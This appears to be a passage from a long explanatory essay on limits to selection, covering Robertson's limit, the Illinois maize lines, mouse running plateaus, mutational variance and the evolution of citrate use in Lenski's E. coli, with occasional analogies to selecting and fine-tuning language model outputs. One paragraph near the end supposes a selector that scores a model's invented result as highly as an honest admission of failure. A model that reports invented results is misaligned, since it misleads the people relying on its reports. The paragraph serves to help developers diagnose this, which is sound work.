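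In the ideal population, there are 2Ne copies of each gene among the parents. Two copies in the next generation come from the same parental copy with probability 1/(2Ne), and in that case they cannot differ. Drift therefore removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the heritable variance per generation. If selection itself removes a negligible amount, and its strength stays the same, each response is smaller than the last by that fraction. Starting from a first response of R₁, the total is

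R₁ × (1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + …) = 2Ne × R₁

Under *Robertson's limit*, which Alan Robertson published in 1960, selection can move a closed population by at most 2Ne times its first generation's response, where Ne is the effective population size. The population covers half that distance in about 1.4Ne generations. The limit applies to the variation present at the start, excluding new mutations, and assumes that selection on each allele is weaker than drift.

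The formula shows that selecting too strictly lowers the limit. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* notes that picking only a few extreme individuals increases the short-term response but reduces the long-term one. If a breeder measures 60 plants in each generation and Ne equals the number kept, the limit is proportional to the number kept multiplied by the selection intensity.

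| Plants kept, out of 60 | Selection intensity | Number kept × intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.06 | 6 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 17 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 24 |

Keeping three plants gives the fastest start but the lowest limit. The limit is highest when the breeder keeps half of the plants, but each generation's response is then 43% smaller than if the breeder kept 12. Best-of-N doesn't face this trade-off, because discarding all but one answer doesn't change the model.

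The Illinois high-oil line gained more than Robertson's limit allows. Dudley reports that by generation 70 the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that a plant's two copies of a gene descend from the same founding copy, was above 0.8 in all four lines, which implies that Ne was at most about 22. With a first response of 2.2 g/kg, the formula then allows a total gain of roughly 97 g/kg, but the high-oil line had gained 177 g/kg by generation 100 and was still gaining. The first response is uncertain, but even the larger value in the LibreTexts example, 3.2 g/kg, would put the limit at 141 g/kg.

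A likely reason is that the favourable alleles were uncommon at first and selection on some of them was stronger than drift. As an allele's frequency rises from 0.22 to 0.50, the variance it contributes grows by 46%. An allele that starts at 0.01 contributes 25 times as much variance when it reaches 0.50, so it can barely affect the response at first but contribute much more later. Dudley favours this explanation, together with interactions between genes. New mutations probably also contributed, though Hill attributes most of the response to variation in the founders.

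### What interactions between genes change

In *epistasis*, an allele's effect depends on which alleles the plant carries at other loci. Selection can then make a useless allele useful by changing the rest of the genome. In *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, Paixao and Barton (2016) worked out how much this adds to the total response, assuming no mutation and interactions that do not systematically favour either direction.

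Robertson's argument still holds when drift is stronger than selection on individual alleles, but the usable variation then includes variance from interactions between genes. In organisms with one copy of each gene, the total response is proportional to all of the initial genetic variance. In organisms with two copies, such as maize, variance from interactions between pairs of genes counts double. Suppose 80% of a trait's genetic variance is additive, meaning that the effects of single alleles add up, and 20% comes from interactions between pairs. Compared with a fully additive trait with the same total variance, the first response is 20% smaller because it uses only the additive part, but the total response is 20% larger (0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2).

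When selection is stronger than drift, interactions between genes increase the total response only if some alleles that were harmful at first become favourable as the others change. The initial variances no longer predict the outcome, which depends on how particular combinations of genes affect the trait. Barton thinks the overall effect of interactions is modest in both cases.

Recent simulations also find that interactions slow the early response. In *Family-based selection*, populations with and without interactions reached a similar value after 100 generations. In *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture*, the population with the most complex interactions started slowly but had overtaken a population with simpler interactions by generation 40.

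The evidence from maize on whether loci interact is mixed. When breeders crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines, the offspring had less oil than the average of their parents. When they crossed the high-oil line with its own reversed branch, the offspring had more than the parental average. Dudley argues that interactions between loci can explain both results, whereas low-oil alleles masking high-oil ones could explain only the first. But in the mapping study Hill describes, the loci acted almost independently of each other.

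### Plateaus with variation left over

A line can stop responding to selection long before its genetic variation runs out. The low-oil maize line stopped responding because oil content cannot fall below zero. Hill presumes that the low-protein line has reached the least protein a viable seed can have. Both lines still had significant genetic variation at generation 65.

Mice bred for wheel running are harder to explain. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began in 1993 with 224 mice. Researchers founded eight lines of ten breeding pairs each, four for selection and four as controls. In the selected lines, each young mouse had a wheel for six days, and the male and female who ran furthest in each family on the last two days became parents. After about 22 generations, three of the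 four selected lines levelled off at 2.5 to 3 times as many wheel turns as the controls, and the fourth did so a few generations later. The experiment has since passed its 100th generation.

Drift cannot easily explain such an early stop. Every family supplied one male and one female, so the formula above gives an Ne of about 40, and half of the possible response should have remained after 55 generations. DNA from generation 61 was also still very diverse, including at places in the genome where the selected lines differed from the controls.

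Hillis and colleagues propose a physical constraint. Suppose that ten alleles can each make a mouse run further, but any five are enough for it to reach the distance at which its joints hurt too much to continue. Selection then stops favouring a sixth. The line stops improving, and alleles can replace each other without visibly changing how far the mice run. Hillis and colleagues simulated the experiment with and without a heritable cap on running. The simulated lines reached a plateau like the real one when the cap was included, while progress without it slowed but never clearly levelled off.

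This makes a constraint plausible, but Hillis and colleagues had chosen the cap to match the distance at which the real mice levelled off. The simulation also did not reproduce the genetic changes. In the real mice, 258 regions of the genome distinguished selected lines from controls at generation 22 and only 11 did at generation 61, and the strongest regions at the two generations overlapped little. About 9% of the individual sites that differed at generation 22 still differed at generation 61. In the simulation, 32% did with the cap and 33% without it, and allowing for sampling errors lowered the capped figure only to 23%. Hillis and colleagues suspect that interactions between genes explain some of the gap.

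In other cases the environment sets the limit. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* describes quail selected for body weight that stopped getting heavier around generation 25 and started again on a better diet. In the high-protein maize line, the response per generation rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so the fertiliser presumably revealed genetic differences that poor soil had hidden. A plateau therefore doesn't show that the population has run out of useful variation. Reversing selection or changing the conditions can help distinguish these causes.

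### Changes nobody selected for

The Illinois breeders chose plants for the oil lines by their oil content, but other parts of the kernel changed too. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil line, oil rose from 161 to 224 g/kg while starch fell from 435 to 336 g/kg. Ordinary modern maize is about 72% starch, so by generation 100 the line had less than half the usual amount. Some loss is unavoidable, since more oil in a kilogram of kernels leaves less room for everything else. But starch fell by 99 g/kg, more than the combined rise of 73 g/kg in oil and protein. In the high-protein line, starch fell from 327 to 234 g/kg between generations 67 and 99, while oil did not change significantly.

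A trait can change during selection without selection causing the change. Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 109 to about 150 g/kg in both the high-oil and the low-oil lines. If a genetic link between oil and protein had been the only cause, protein should have risen in one line and fallen in the other.

Side effects in farm animals have been more serious. Between 1957 and 2001, breeders made meat chickens about five times as heavy at eight weeks, and at least 80% of the difference was genetic. Hill reports that intensive selection for a few traits also gave poultry weaker legs and lower survival, and made dairy cattle less fertile. Breeders responded by selecting for leg strength, survival and fertility as well, and the chickens' legs and survival have since improved.

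## Selecting from inbred lines with almost no variation

Robertson's limit covers only the variation present when selection begins, so it is close to zero for a population that starts with almost none. Lasting progress then has to come from new mutations. Geneticists can measure this progress by selecting within an *inbred line*, a stock whose members are nearly identical because their ancestors mated with close relatives or fertilised themselves. Each generation of self-fertilisation (selfing) halves the share of loci at which a plant carries two different alleles, so after 12 generations only about one in 4,000 of the original differences within a plant should remain.

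### Early and late maize from the same seed

In *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010) started with commercial seed of two inbred maize lines, F252 and MBS847. From each line they bred an early-flowering and a late-flowering population in open fields in France. In 1993 they sowed about 60 plants per line and kept the three earliest and three latest to flower. From 1997, they selected the ten most extreme plants in each population, favouring those with heavy kernels, self-pollinated them and grew about 100 offspring of each for the next generation.

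Keeping 1% of the plants gives a selection intensity of 2.67, nearly twice that in Illinois, where the breeders kept a fifth. The effective population size was only 3 to 20. The selected plants also never crossed with each other, so favourable alleles from different plants could not combine as they had in Illinois.

Even so, three of the four populations changed significantly within seven generations. The late MBS847 population flowered 0.40 days later per generation, and the early F252 population 0.18 days earlier. The late F252 population flowered about a day later per generation, or 0.34 days later excluding one branch of very late plants. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, reanalysed these generations family by family and found a significant response in the early MBS847 families too. Measured in degree-days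 (accumulated warmth), the early and late families had moved about 150 apart, comparable to the whole range of flowering times among hybrids grown in northern Europe.

The experiment continued to generation 16. The early families kept flowering earlier, by 4.4 to 5.8 degree-days per generation, compared with 6.0 to 11.2 before. Three of the five late families stopped responding to selection, although they still varied genetically. Their latest-flowering plants could not ripen seed before the season ended, so the researchers could not breed from them. The very late F252 family kept flowering later until generation 14, when it no longer produced viable offspring.

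### How much variation mutation adds

*Mutational variance*, Vm, is the new heritable variance that mutation adds to a trait in one generation. To measure it, researchers split an inbred stock into many lines and breed each from very few randomly chosen individuals, so that selection has little effect. The lines diverge as they accumulate different mutations, and researchers calculate Vm from the rate of divergence.

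Geneticists usually express Vm as a fraction of the environmental variance, VE, the variance among genetically identical individuals. Hill reports that this fraction is around 0.1% for many traits and species. In a population with a heritability of one-third, the existing additive variance is half of VE, or about 500 times what mutation adds in a generation.

The fraction may be higher in mammals. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, kept 55 lines of inbred mice for 21 generations. For body weight at six weeks, one method gave 0.93% and another 0.31%, both with wide margins of error.

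Traits also differ in how many genes can alter them. Yang and Rifkin (2020), in *A larger target leads to faster evolution*, discuss a developmental decision in nematode worms that evolves quickly because many genes control it, even though the mutation rate is not unusually high. Flowering time in maize is probably a large target for mutation too, since geneticists have mapped nearly a hundred regions of the genome that affect it.

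### The steady rate of progress

Drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the additive variance, VA, in each generation, and mutation adds Vm. If the mutations are neutral, meaning that they do not affect survival or fertility, and selection removes little variance itself, then

next generation's VA = VA × (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + Vm

The variance stops changing when the loss, VA/(2Ne), equals the gain, Vm. It therefore settles at

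VA = 2Ne × Vm

In the breeder's equation, the response is i × h × σA, which is the same as i × VA/σP, where i is the selection intensity and σP is the standard deviation of the measured trait. Substituting the settled variance gives

response per generation = 2Ne × i × Vm/σP

When new mutation is the only source of variation, selection eventually shifts a trait's average by 2Ne × i × Vm/σP per generation, and this can continue as long as mutation keeps supplying useful alleles.

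Suppose the effective population size (Ne) is 50, mutation adds additive variance each generation (Vm) equal to 0.1% of the environmental variance (VE), and breeders keep the top fifth, which gives a selection intensity (i) of 1.40. The additive variance settles at 10% of VE, so heritability is 9% and the response is 0.13 environmental standard deviations per generation. A population with a heritability of one-third would start at 0.57, more than four times as fast.

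A uniform population takes a long time to reach its steady rate of response, because variance builds up as slowly as drift would remove it. It reaches half that rate in about 1.4Ne generations, or 69 in this example. The table compares the response from new mutation alone with that from standing variation alone, in environmental standard deviations per generation.

| Generations since the start | New mutation only | Standing variation only |
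|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.116 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.133 | 0.005 |

After about 180 generations, new mutations contribute more to progress than the variation present at the start. A breeder who selected from a uniform stock for a decade would gain almost nothing, but in a very long programme most of the later progress would come from mutations that arose along the way.

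The formula probably overstates what large populations can achieve. It predicts that mutation alone would sustain a heritability of one-third at an Ne of 250, but Hill notes that heritability does not follow population size so closely, because many mutations are harmful. Some mutations found in selection experiments reduced viability or fertility, and stayed in the population only because their effect on the selected trait was large enough to compensate.

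Useful mutations can also interfere with each other's spread. In a population without recombination, a mutation that spreads to every member eliminates all the useful alleles that its first carrier lacked. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) shows that even with recombination, this interference can become so strong that additional beneficial mutations hardly speed up adaptation.

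Breeders are also limited by having to recognise a useful mutation before they can select it. Hill calculates that of the more than 40 billion chickens farmers raise each year, over 50 carry a new mutation at any given site in the genome. But breeders select within much smaller populations, and they could not pick out a commercial bird whose new mutation made it slightly heavier. Hill thinks they might notice one that resisted a disease.

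A language model with fixed weights has no counterpart to Vm, because drawing more answers does not change it.

### Old variation or new mutations?

The French maize changed far faster than this theory predicts for a uniform stock. With the experiment's selection intensity, an Ne of ten and the typical Vm of 0.1% of VE, seven generations of new mutation would move the average by about 0.05 environmental standard deviations. The late MBS847 population moved by about three days, which is at least 0.8 standard deviations even at the highest plant-to-plant variation the researchers considered. Either mutation added much more variance than usual, or the seed was less uniform than expected from its pedigree.

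The original seed certainly contained some genetic variation. Durand and colleagues found in 2010 that one of 31 F252 plants from that seed carried a single copy of an allele associated with late flowering. In the late population, the allele's frequency rose from 1.6% to 67% in seven generations. Drift alone produced such a rise in fewer than 1% of simulations. Plants with two copies flowered about four days later than plants with none, and the locus accounted for 35% of the variation in that population.

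To estimate the contribution of mutation, they excluded the very late branch and fitted models with different mixtures of old and new variation. If all the variation was new, Vm had to be as high as 3.3% of VE. If some was already present in the original seed, the estimates for the three populations that had responded were 1.3% to 2.5%, still 13 to 25 times the usual 0.1%.

Durand and colleagues also simulated the experiment without new mutations. Many of the simulated populations moved as far in total as the real ones, but their progress usually slowed after about two generations as the initial variation ran out. Three of the real populations progressed at a steady rate, which suggests that new mutations contributed. However, seven generations is not many for judging whether progress is steady, and the researchers say their argument is not a formal proof.

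The later generations provide better evidence. Durand and colleagues reported in 2015 that, of about 29,000 sites tested in the genome, 1.9% still varied within F252 and 0.19% within MBS847. These figures are roughly 80 and 8 times what 12 generations of selfing should leave. But the two lines responded about equally, even though F252 started with ten times as much variation. All 42 genetic markers that varied in the original seed had also become fixed in the selected plants by generation 7, at the rate that selfing predicts. Selection could still act on differences between branches of a family that had fixed different alleles, but only until one branch replaced the others. Initial variation is therefore unlikely to explain nine more generations of progress in the early families.

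The same markers revealed no new mutations, although Durand and colleagues expected about 800 per population in the gene-containing parts of the genome. They call this a paradox and suggest that a few mutations may have had large effects that depended on the rest of the genome, so each could contribute more as other genes changed. Such interactions can increase the effects of a few mutations but can't create heritable differences between plants with identical genomes.

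The absence of new markers is weak evidence against new mutations, because the method could easily miss a few hundred of them. The 800 mutations are the total expected over 16 generations, but the researchers had searched for markers only in the first seven, when about 340 would have arisen. They estimated that F252 could have started with more than 3 million differences in its genes, and the markers detected 33 of them, or about one in 100,000. Even if there were 100 times fewer initial differences, the markers would detect only about one in 1,000. The method would also miss changes caused by transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move around the genome.

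### What sequencing can settle

An inbred line is never wholly uniform, because mutation keeps adding differences while inbreeding removes them. Selection in such a line may therefore have used variation that was there from the start. Chebib and colleagues sequenced the brother and sister that founded their mouse lines. The pair's ancestors had been inbred for several hundred generations, yet there were 130 single-letter differences within and between the two genomes, about as many as a balance between mutation and inbreeding should produce. Most of this initial variation therefore came from fairly recent mutations.

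Researchers can find out when each variant appeared by sequencing the founders and their descendants. A variant present in a later plant but in none of the founders is new. The researchers must still show that it affects the trait, for example by following it through the pedigree, since most mutations do not. They also need to sequence the actual founders, because a sample of the seed can miss a rare allele. Testing only ten of the F252 plants would have left about a 72% chance of missing the late-flowering allele. Finding no carriers among all 31 would have shown only that fewer than about one in ten plants from that seed carried it.

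### When most mutations push the same way

The formula for the steady rate predicts equal progress whether selection is for an increase or a decrease in a trait, because it includes the variance that mutation adds but not the direction of its effects. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment that contradicts this prediction. Researchers started with nearly identical *C. elegans* worms and selected for larger bodies in some lines and smaller bodies in others for 48 generations. The lines selected for small size shrank quickly, but the lines selected for large size did not grow. The likely explanation is *mutational bias*, meaning that new mutations tend to make these worms smaller.

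Suppose one worm in ten has a new mutation, and every mutation reduces body size by 0.1 environmental standard deviations. Mutation then lowers the average size by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation, and Vm is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1% of VE. If half of the mutations increased size by the same amount instead, Vm would be the same but the average would not change. Selection for small size can succeed in both cases, but selection for large size can succeed only in the second, because in the first the largest worms are those without mutations, which are no larger than their ancestors.

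Bias is easy to confuse with a change in the environment. Tail length in the mouse lines fell by 5.0% over the experiment. Chebib and colleagues had also frozen embryos descended from the founders, and they later raised these as controls alongside the other mice. The lines' tails were only 1.1% shorter than the controls' tails, so most of the decline was not genetic.

A line's history can influence the bias. Breeders had already selected both French maize lines intensively for early flowering, so new mutations were more likely to disrupt that adaptation and delay flowering than to make it even earlier. Durand and colleagues suggest this is one reason the late populations responded more strongly at first. *A successive time-to-event model of phyllochron dynamics for hypothesis testing*, a later analysis of these lines, found that the late plants tended to produce more leaves, which is enough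 to delay flowering.

*Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?* (Baer and Teotónio, 2026) discusses a direct test of whether the starting genotype matters. King and McGuigan let mutations accumulate for 32 generations in inbred strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata*, with about 64 lines per strain, and measured wing size. In the four strains they could analyse, wings became smaller in the smallest strain and the two largest, with a steeper decline in the large strains. In the strain of intermediate size, mutation added no detectable variance. If mutation rates were the same in every strain, the effects of mutations must have depended on the genes already present. A Vm measured in one strain may therefore be a poor guide to how far selection could move another strain, or even the same strain after selection has changed it.

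## How E. coli came to use citrate after 31,000 generations

Traits such as oil content and flowering time depend on many genes, so mutation keeps supplying small differences for selection to act on. Other abilities depend on one or two particular mutations, and a population makes no visible progress until they occur. In one experiment, a population of E. coli took about 15 years to start using citrate, which had been in its flask from the first day.

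### Twelve populations and an unused food

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day his laboratory transfers 1% of every population to fresh medium, where the cells multiply until they run out of glucose. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through more than 2,000 generations a year. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

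The medium also contains citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) gives the amounts as 139 micromoles of glucose and 1,700 of citrate per litre. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about 12 times as much carbon as the glucose. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had added it to help penicillin kill bacteria in an unrelated procedure. Later laboratories never reduced the amount.

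*E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but normally cannot import it when oxygen is present. It has a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, but switches it on only when there is no oxygen.

In January 2003 one of the 12 flasks was cloudier than the others. Lenski's group suspected contamination, discarded the culture and restarted the population from a frozen sample. The new culture was also cloudy within three weeks, and tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* from the same population, growing on citrate. The group later found from frozen samples that weak citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500 and strong ones by about generation 33,000. The population then grew several times larger, although *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* notes that some cells unable to use citrate survived alongside the new type.

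### How long a population waits for a mutation

Adaptation is *mutation-limited* when the next useful mutation takes much longer to appear than to spread through the population. The time it takes to appear depends on the number of cells, N, the probability μ that a cell acquires the useful mutation in one generation, and the mutation's advantage, s. A mutant with s = 0.01 leaves 1% more offspring per generation than its competitors. Useful mutations arise Nμ times per generation.

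Most of them soon disappear by chance, because each starts in a single cell. Let x be the probability that a mutant's line survives. Suppose the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s, following a Poisson distribution. The line dies out only if the line of every offspring does, which gives

1 − x = e^(−(1 + s)x)

When s is small, the solution is close to x = 2s. Mutations that will spread therefore arise 2Nμs times per generation, and

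expected wait = 1/(2Nμs) generations

In a population of N cells, a mutation that arises with probability μ per cell per generation and gives a fitness advantage s takes about 1/(2Nμs) generations to appear in a cell whose lineage survives.

For Lenski's populations, Leon and colleagues use a population size (N) of 3.3 × 10⁷ and a rate of useful mutations of every kind (μ) of 10⁻⁷ per cell per generation, so each population gains 3.3 useful mutations per generation. If each mutation has an advantage of 1%, about 2% of them survive, and the expected wait for one that survives is 1/(2 × 3.3 × 0.01), or about 15 generations.

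A mutation with a 1% advantage needs about 1,700 generations to grow from one cell to a large share of the population (ln N / s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage). By then, more than 100 other useful mutations would have survived the early period when they could be lost by chance. The supply of mutations therefore does not limit ordinary improvements in these populations. The bacteria in this experiment also do not exchange genes, so useful mutations in different lineages compete instead of combining.

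The ability to use citrate took far longer than 15 generations to appear. Either the necessary mutation was much rarer than an ordinary useful one, or something prevented it from spreading.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

In a study published in 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski tested whether citrate use needed only one extremely rare mutation, or whether earlier mutations had first made the ability easier to evolve. They revived cells from different points in the population's history and looked for new citrate users among their descendants. If only one rare mutation was needed, cells from any period should be equally likely to produce citrate users.

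No citrate users appeared among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 × 10¹² cells from 60 clones (cultures that each descend from a single cell) sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced citrate users significantly more often, though still very rarely. Leon and colleagues report that all the successful clones came from generation 20,000 or later, and that the branch of the population that eventually evolved the ability had the highest success rate.

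The ancestor produced no detectable citrate users in the experiments, so by the 3/n rule, fewer than about one cell in 2.8 × 10¹² became a detectable user. A population of 3.3 × 10⁷ cells would then produce at most one such mutant every 85,000 generations on average. If citrate use gave an advantage of 1%, only one in 50 of these mutants would survive, so 12 populations together would need more than 350,000 generations on average to produce a survivor. A success by generation 31,500 would have been unlikely if the rate had stayed the same as in the ancestor.

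Blount concluded that earlier mutations had raised the rate at which citrate users appeared. This is a form of *potentiation*, in which earlier mutations make a later one more likely to occur or more useful.

The mutation that first allowed citrate use rearranged existing genes. A section of the chromosome containing *citT*, the gene for the citrate transporter, was duplicated, which placed one copy beside the *promoter* of another gene, *rnk*. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls when the gene next to it is active, and the *rnk* promoter is active when oxygen is present. The cell could now make the transporter in Lenski's flasks, which contained oxygen.

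This produced only weak citrate users, because the transporter exports succinate or a similar molecule for each citrate it imports, so the cell gains six carbon atoms and loses four. A second mutation switched on a gene called *dctA*, which let the cell take the succinate back in and use citrate well. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, note that strains built with just these two changes can use citrate fully. The potentiating mutations were therefore not essential for using citrate, so they must have affected how the population evolved that ability.

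### Direct selection finds citrate users within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argue that the long delay was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. They point to a 1982 experiment in which Barry Hall accidentally obtained citrate-using bacteria within two weeks. Hall was trying to select bacteria that could live on a different substance, but his starving cells began growing on the citrate in the medium.

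Van Hofwegen and colleagues distinguish *direct selection*, under which only the desired mutant can grow, from a *screen*, under which its parent can grow too. They consider Lenski's experiment an unintended screen, since every cell could live on glucose. For direct selection, they kept bacteria in a medium with citrate as the only food. In other flasks, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then waited a week before each transfer instead of a day. Once the cells had used up the glucose or glycerol, they had only citrate for most of the week.

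A team outside Lenski's lab isolated 46 independent *E. coli* mutants that could use citrate. Mutants that used it weakly appeared after as few as 12 generations, and strong users within 100. Most came from K-12, a different laboratory strain from Lenski's. At Lenski's citrate concentration, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 produced citrate users within nine weeks, as did 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's own ancestral strain. Strains without *citT* never produced any. The strong users they sequenced had the same kinds of change as Lenski's, with *citT* next to a new promoter and either extra copies of *dctA* or a mutation in the DNA that controls it.

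The starting densities and weekly dilutions imply that the ancestral strain produced roughly 170 billion cells across its 12 flasks in nine weeks, about a fiftieth of the number of ancestral cells in which Blount found no citrate users. The two experiments used different media and detection methods, so they do not give comparable mutation rates. But the ancestor could clearly produce weak citrate users when conditions allowed them to accumulate.

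Van Hofwegen and colleagues also explain why daily transfers would have removed such cells. Duplications are among the most common mutations in bacteria, so on their account potential citrate users kept appearing. Selection might favour a cell with extra copies of *citT* for a few hours after the glucose ran out, but the next transfer brought fresh glucose, and the burden of carrying the extra copies then put the cell at a disadvantage. Duplications are also easily lost.

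Lenski's choice of strain made citrate use harder to evolve. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) explain that his strain has a small deletion in a gene that the K-12 strain uses to switch on *dctA* in response to succinate. Lenski's bacteria needed an additional mutation to get around this defect. Minnich and Hovde think all 12 populations would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly if Lenski had started with K-12.

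They also argue that chance alone can explain the 15-year wait. They estimate the probability of switching on *citT* at about 10⁻⁵, that of the mutation affecting *dctA* at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, and that of both at about 10⁻¹⁴. Lenski's populations had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by the time citrate use appeared.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both mutations happen in the same cell at the same time, but they can also happen many generations apart. The chance of getting both then depends on how long cells that use citrate weakly survive and how numerous they become. A constant rate would also not explain why later clones evolved citrate use more often in Blount's replays.

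The failure of the other 11 populations to evolve citrate use does little to distinguish Blount's explanation from chance alone, because it is compatible with both. If 12 populations produce one success in 15 years at a constant rate, 11 populations should produce about 1.2 in the next 20 years, with a 29% chance of producing none.

### Why weak users did not last

Leon and colleagues measured how much weak citrate use would have helped or hurt the bacteria at different times. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into clones from later generations. Each modified strain then competed for three days, under Lenski's conditions, against an otherwise matching strain without the active copy. The table shows the results for the ancestor and for clones representative of the lineage that eventually used citrate. The last column estimates how much a typical successful mutation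 raised fitness at the same time. The estimate combines two curves from their analysis, one for the population's fitness and one for the number of useful mutations it had accumulated.

| Period | Effect of weak citrate use on fitness (95% interval) | Typical gain from a successful mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% (0.0 to +3.3) | About 5% at first, 2.3% by generation 5,000 |
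| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% (−7.2 to −3.6) | 1.7% falling to 1.3% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% (−1.3 to +2.0) | 1.2% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% (+1.4 to +3.4) | 1.1% |

At the start, weak citrate use was probably slightly beneficial, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial. A cell that used citrate weakly could outgrow its parent and still lose to a lineage with one of these mutations. By generation 10,000, weak citrate use had become harmful. From generation 29,000 it was beneficial again, and the population had already made most of the easy improvements on glucose, so its 2.4% gain was now better than most alternatives.

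There is only weak evidence that the benefit was larger at generation 29,000 than in the ancestor, where the measured effect was 1.0%, close to the smallest difference the method can detect. The weaker competition may therefore have mattered more than any increase in the benefit. The table also simplifies the history, because it uses only a few clones from each period. Several clones from side branches lost more than 20% of their fitness because active *citT* made them slow to start growing after each transfer.

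Weak citrate users had to survive because only in them could the second mutation produce strong use. At a probability of 10⁻⁹ per cell per generation, the higher of Minnich and Hovde's estimates, that mutation would arise in a weak user about every 60 generations if weak users made up half of a population of 3.3 × 10⁷. If they made up 1%, it would arise in one about every 3,000 generations.

When weak citrate use is harmful, weak users hardly ever last long enough to acquire the second mutation needed for strong use. A mutant with a 5.4% disadvantage leaves about 1/0.054, or 19, cells in total before its line dies out. The chance that one of these cells acquires the second mutation is about one in 54 million. Even if one cell in 100,000 became a weak user in every generation, as Minnich and Hovde estimate, the population would need about 160,000 generations to produce a strong user this way.

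This also helps explain why direct selection was so fast. When citrate is the only food, a cell that uses it badly still beats one that cannot use it. A slow start does little harm when no competitor is growing, and mutations that improve growth on glucose no longer interfere.

### How selection for something else prepared the way

Adaptation made weak citrate use harmful for a period. Leon and colleagues suspect that a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects how cells process energy, caused this, because it arose on the branch where weak citrate use first became harmful. All 12 populations have acquired mutations in this gene, so weak citrate use may have become harmful in the others too. None had lost *citT* or *dctA* by generation 50,000, so they could still evolve the ability to use citrate if later mutations make weak use beneficial again.

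Quandt and colleagues identified one mutation that probably helped to end the period when weak citrate use was harmful. It increased the activity of citrate synthase, an enzyme that helps the cell process acetate, which *E. coli* releases while it grows on glucose and consumes after the glucose is gone. The mutation raised fitness by about 3.5% in one of two clones from generation 25,000, and it helped both when the researchers added extra acetate. When they removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, weak citrate use became strongly harmful.

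Selection had therefore favoured this mutation because it improved growth on acetate, and its benefit for citrate use was incidental. On its own, the mutation made the ancestor grow worse on acetate, so it was useful only after other mutations had changed how the cells processed food. It helped the population evolve citrate use, but once the bacteria could use citrate fully, the mutation slowed their growth, and new mutations then reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level.

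### Too rarely produced, or not rewarded

A desired variant may never become common because the generator rarely produces it, or because selection does not keep it when it appears. Leon and colleagues could tell these explanations apart, which counting successes at the end cannot do, because they made the variant themselves and measured whether selection favoured it. If an inserted variant spreads, the problem is that the generator rarely produces it, but if it disappears, producing it more often will not help much unless selection changes.

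When the generator rarely produces a variant, the remedy is a different generator or starting point, whereas a variant that appears but isn't rewarded needs different selection.

Both remedies helped in the citrate experiments. Weekly transfers changed the selection on Lenski's ancestral strain, and half of its flasks produced weak citrate users within nine weeks. None became strong users in that time, because this strain still needed the additional mutation to switch on *dctA*. Starting from K-12 removed that obstacle, and its flasks produced strong users as well. Without any change in the conditions, only one of Lenski's 12 populations got past both obstacles, and it took 33,000 generations.

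A developer can run a similar check on a language model by writing an example of the missing behaviour and seeing how the selector scores it. If a hand-written admission of failure scores no higher than an invented result, sampling more answers will not solve the problem. The same check works for intermediate steps, such as an answer that expresses doubt about a result without admitting that the task failed. If the selector does not score that answer higher either, training on the selected answers will not make it more common, just as the first weak citrate users gained no advantage in the glucose-fed flasks.

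## Retraining image generators on their own selected pictures

When a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best outputs, each round of selection builds on the last. Image generators already go through this loop. Midjourney, a commercial image service, can answer a request with four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the training dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures. A generator trained on them learns from pictures that an earlier generator made and people selected.

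### What carries over between rounds

In each round, the developer generates pictures, keeps the ones that people or a reward model prefer, and fine-tunes the generator on them. Unlike best-of-N, which has no effect on later requests, fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make pictures like the chosen ones more likely, and later rounds start from the updated weights.

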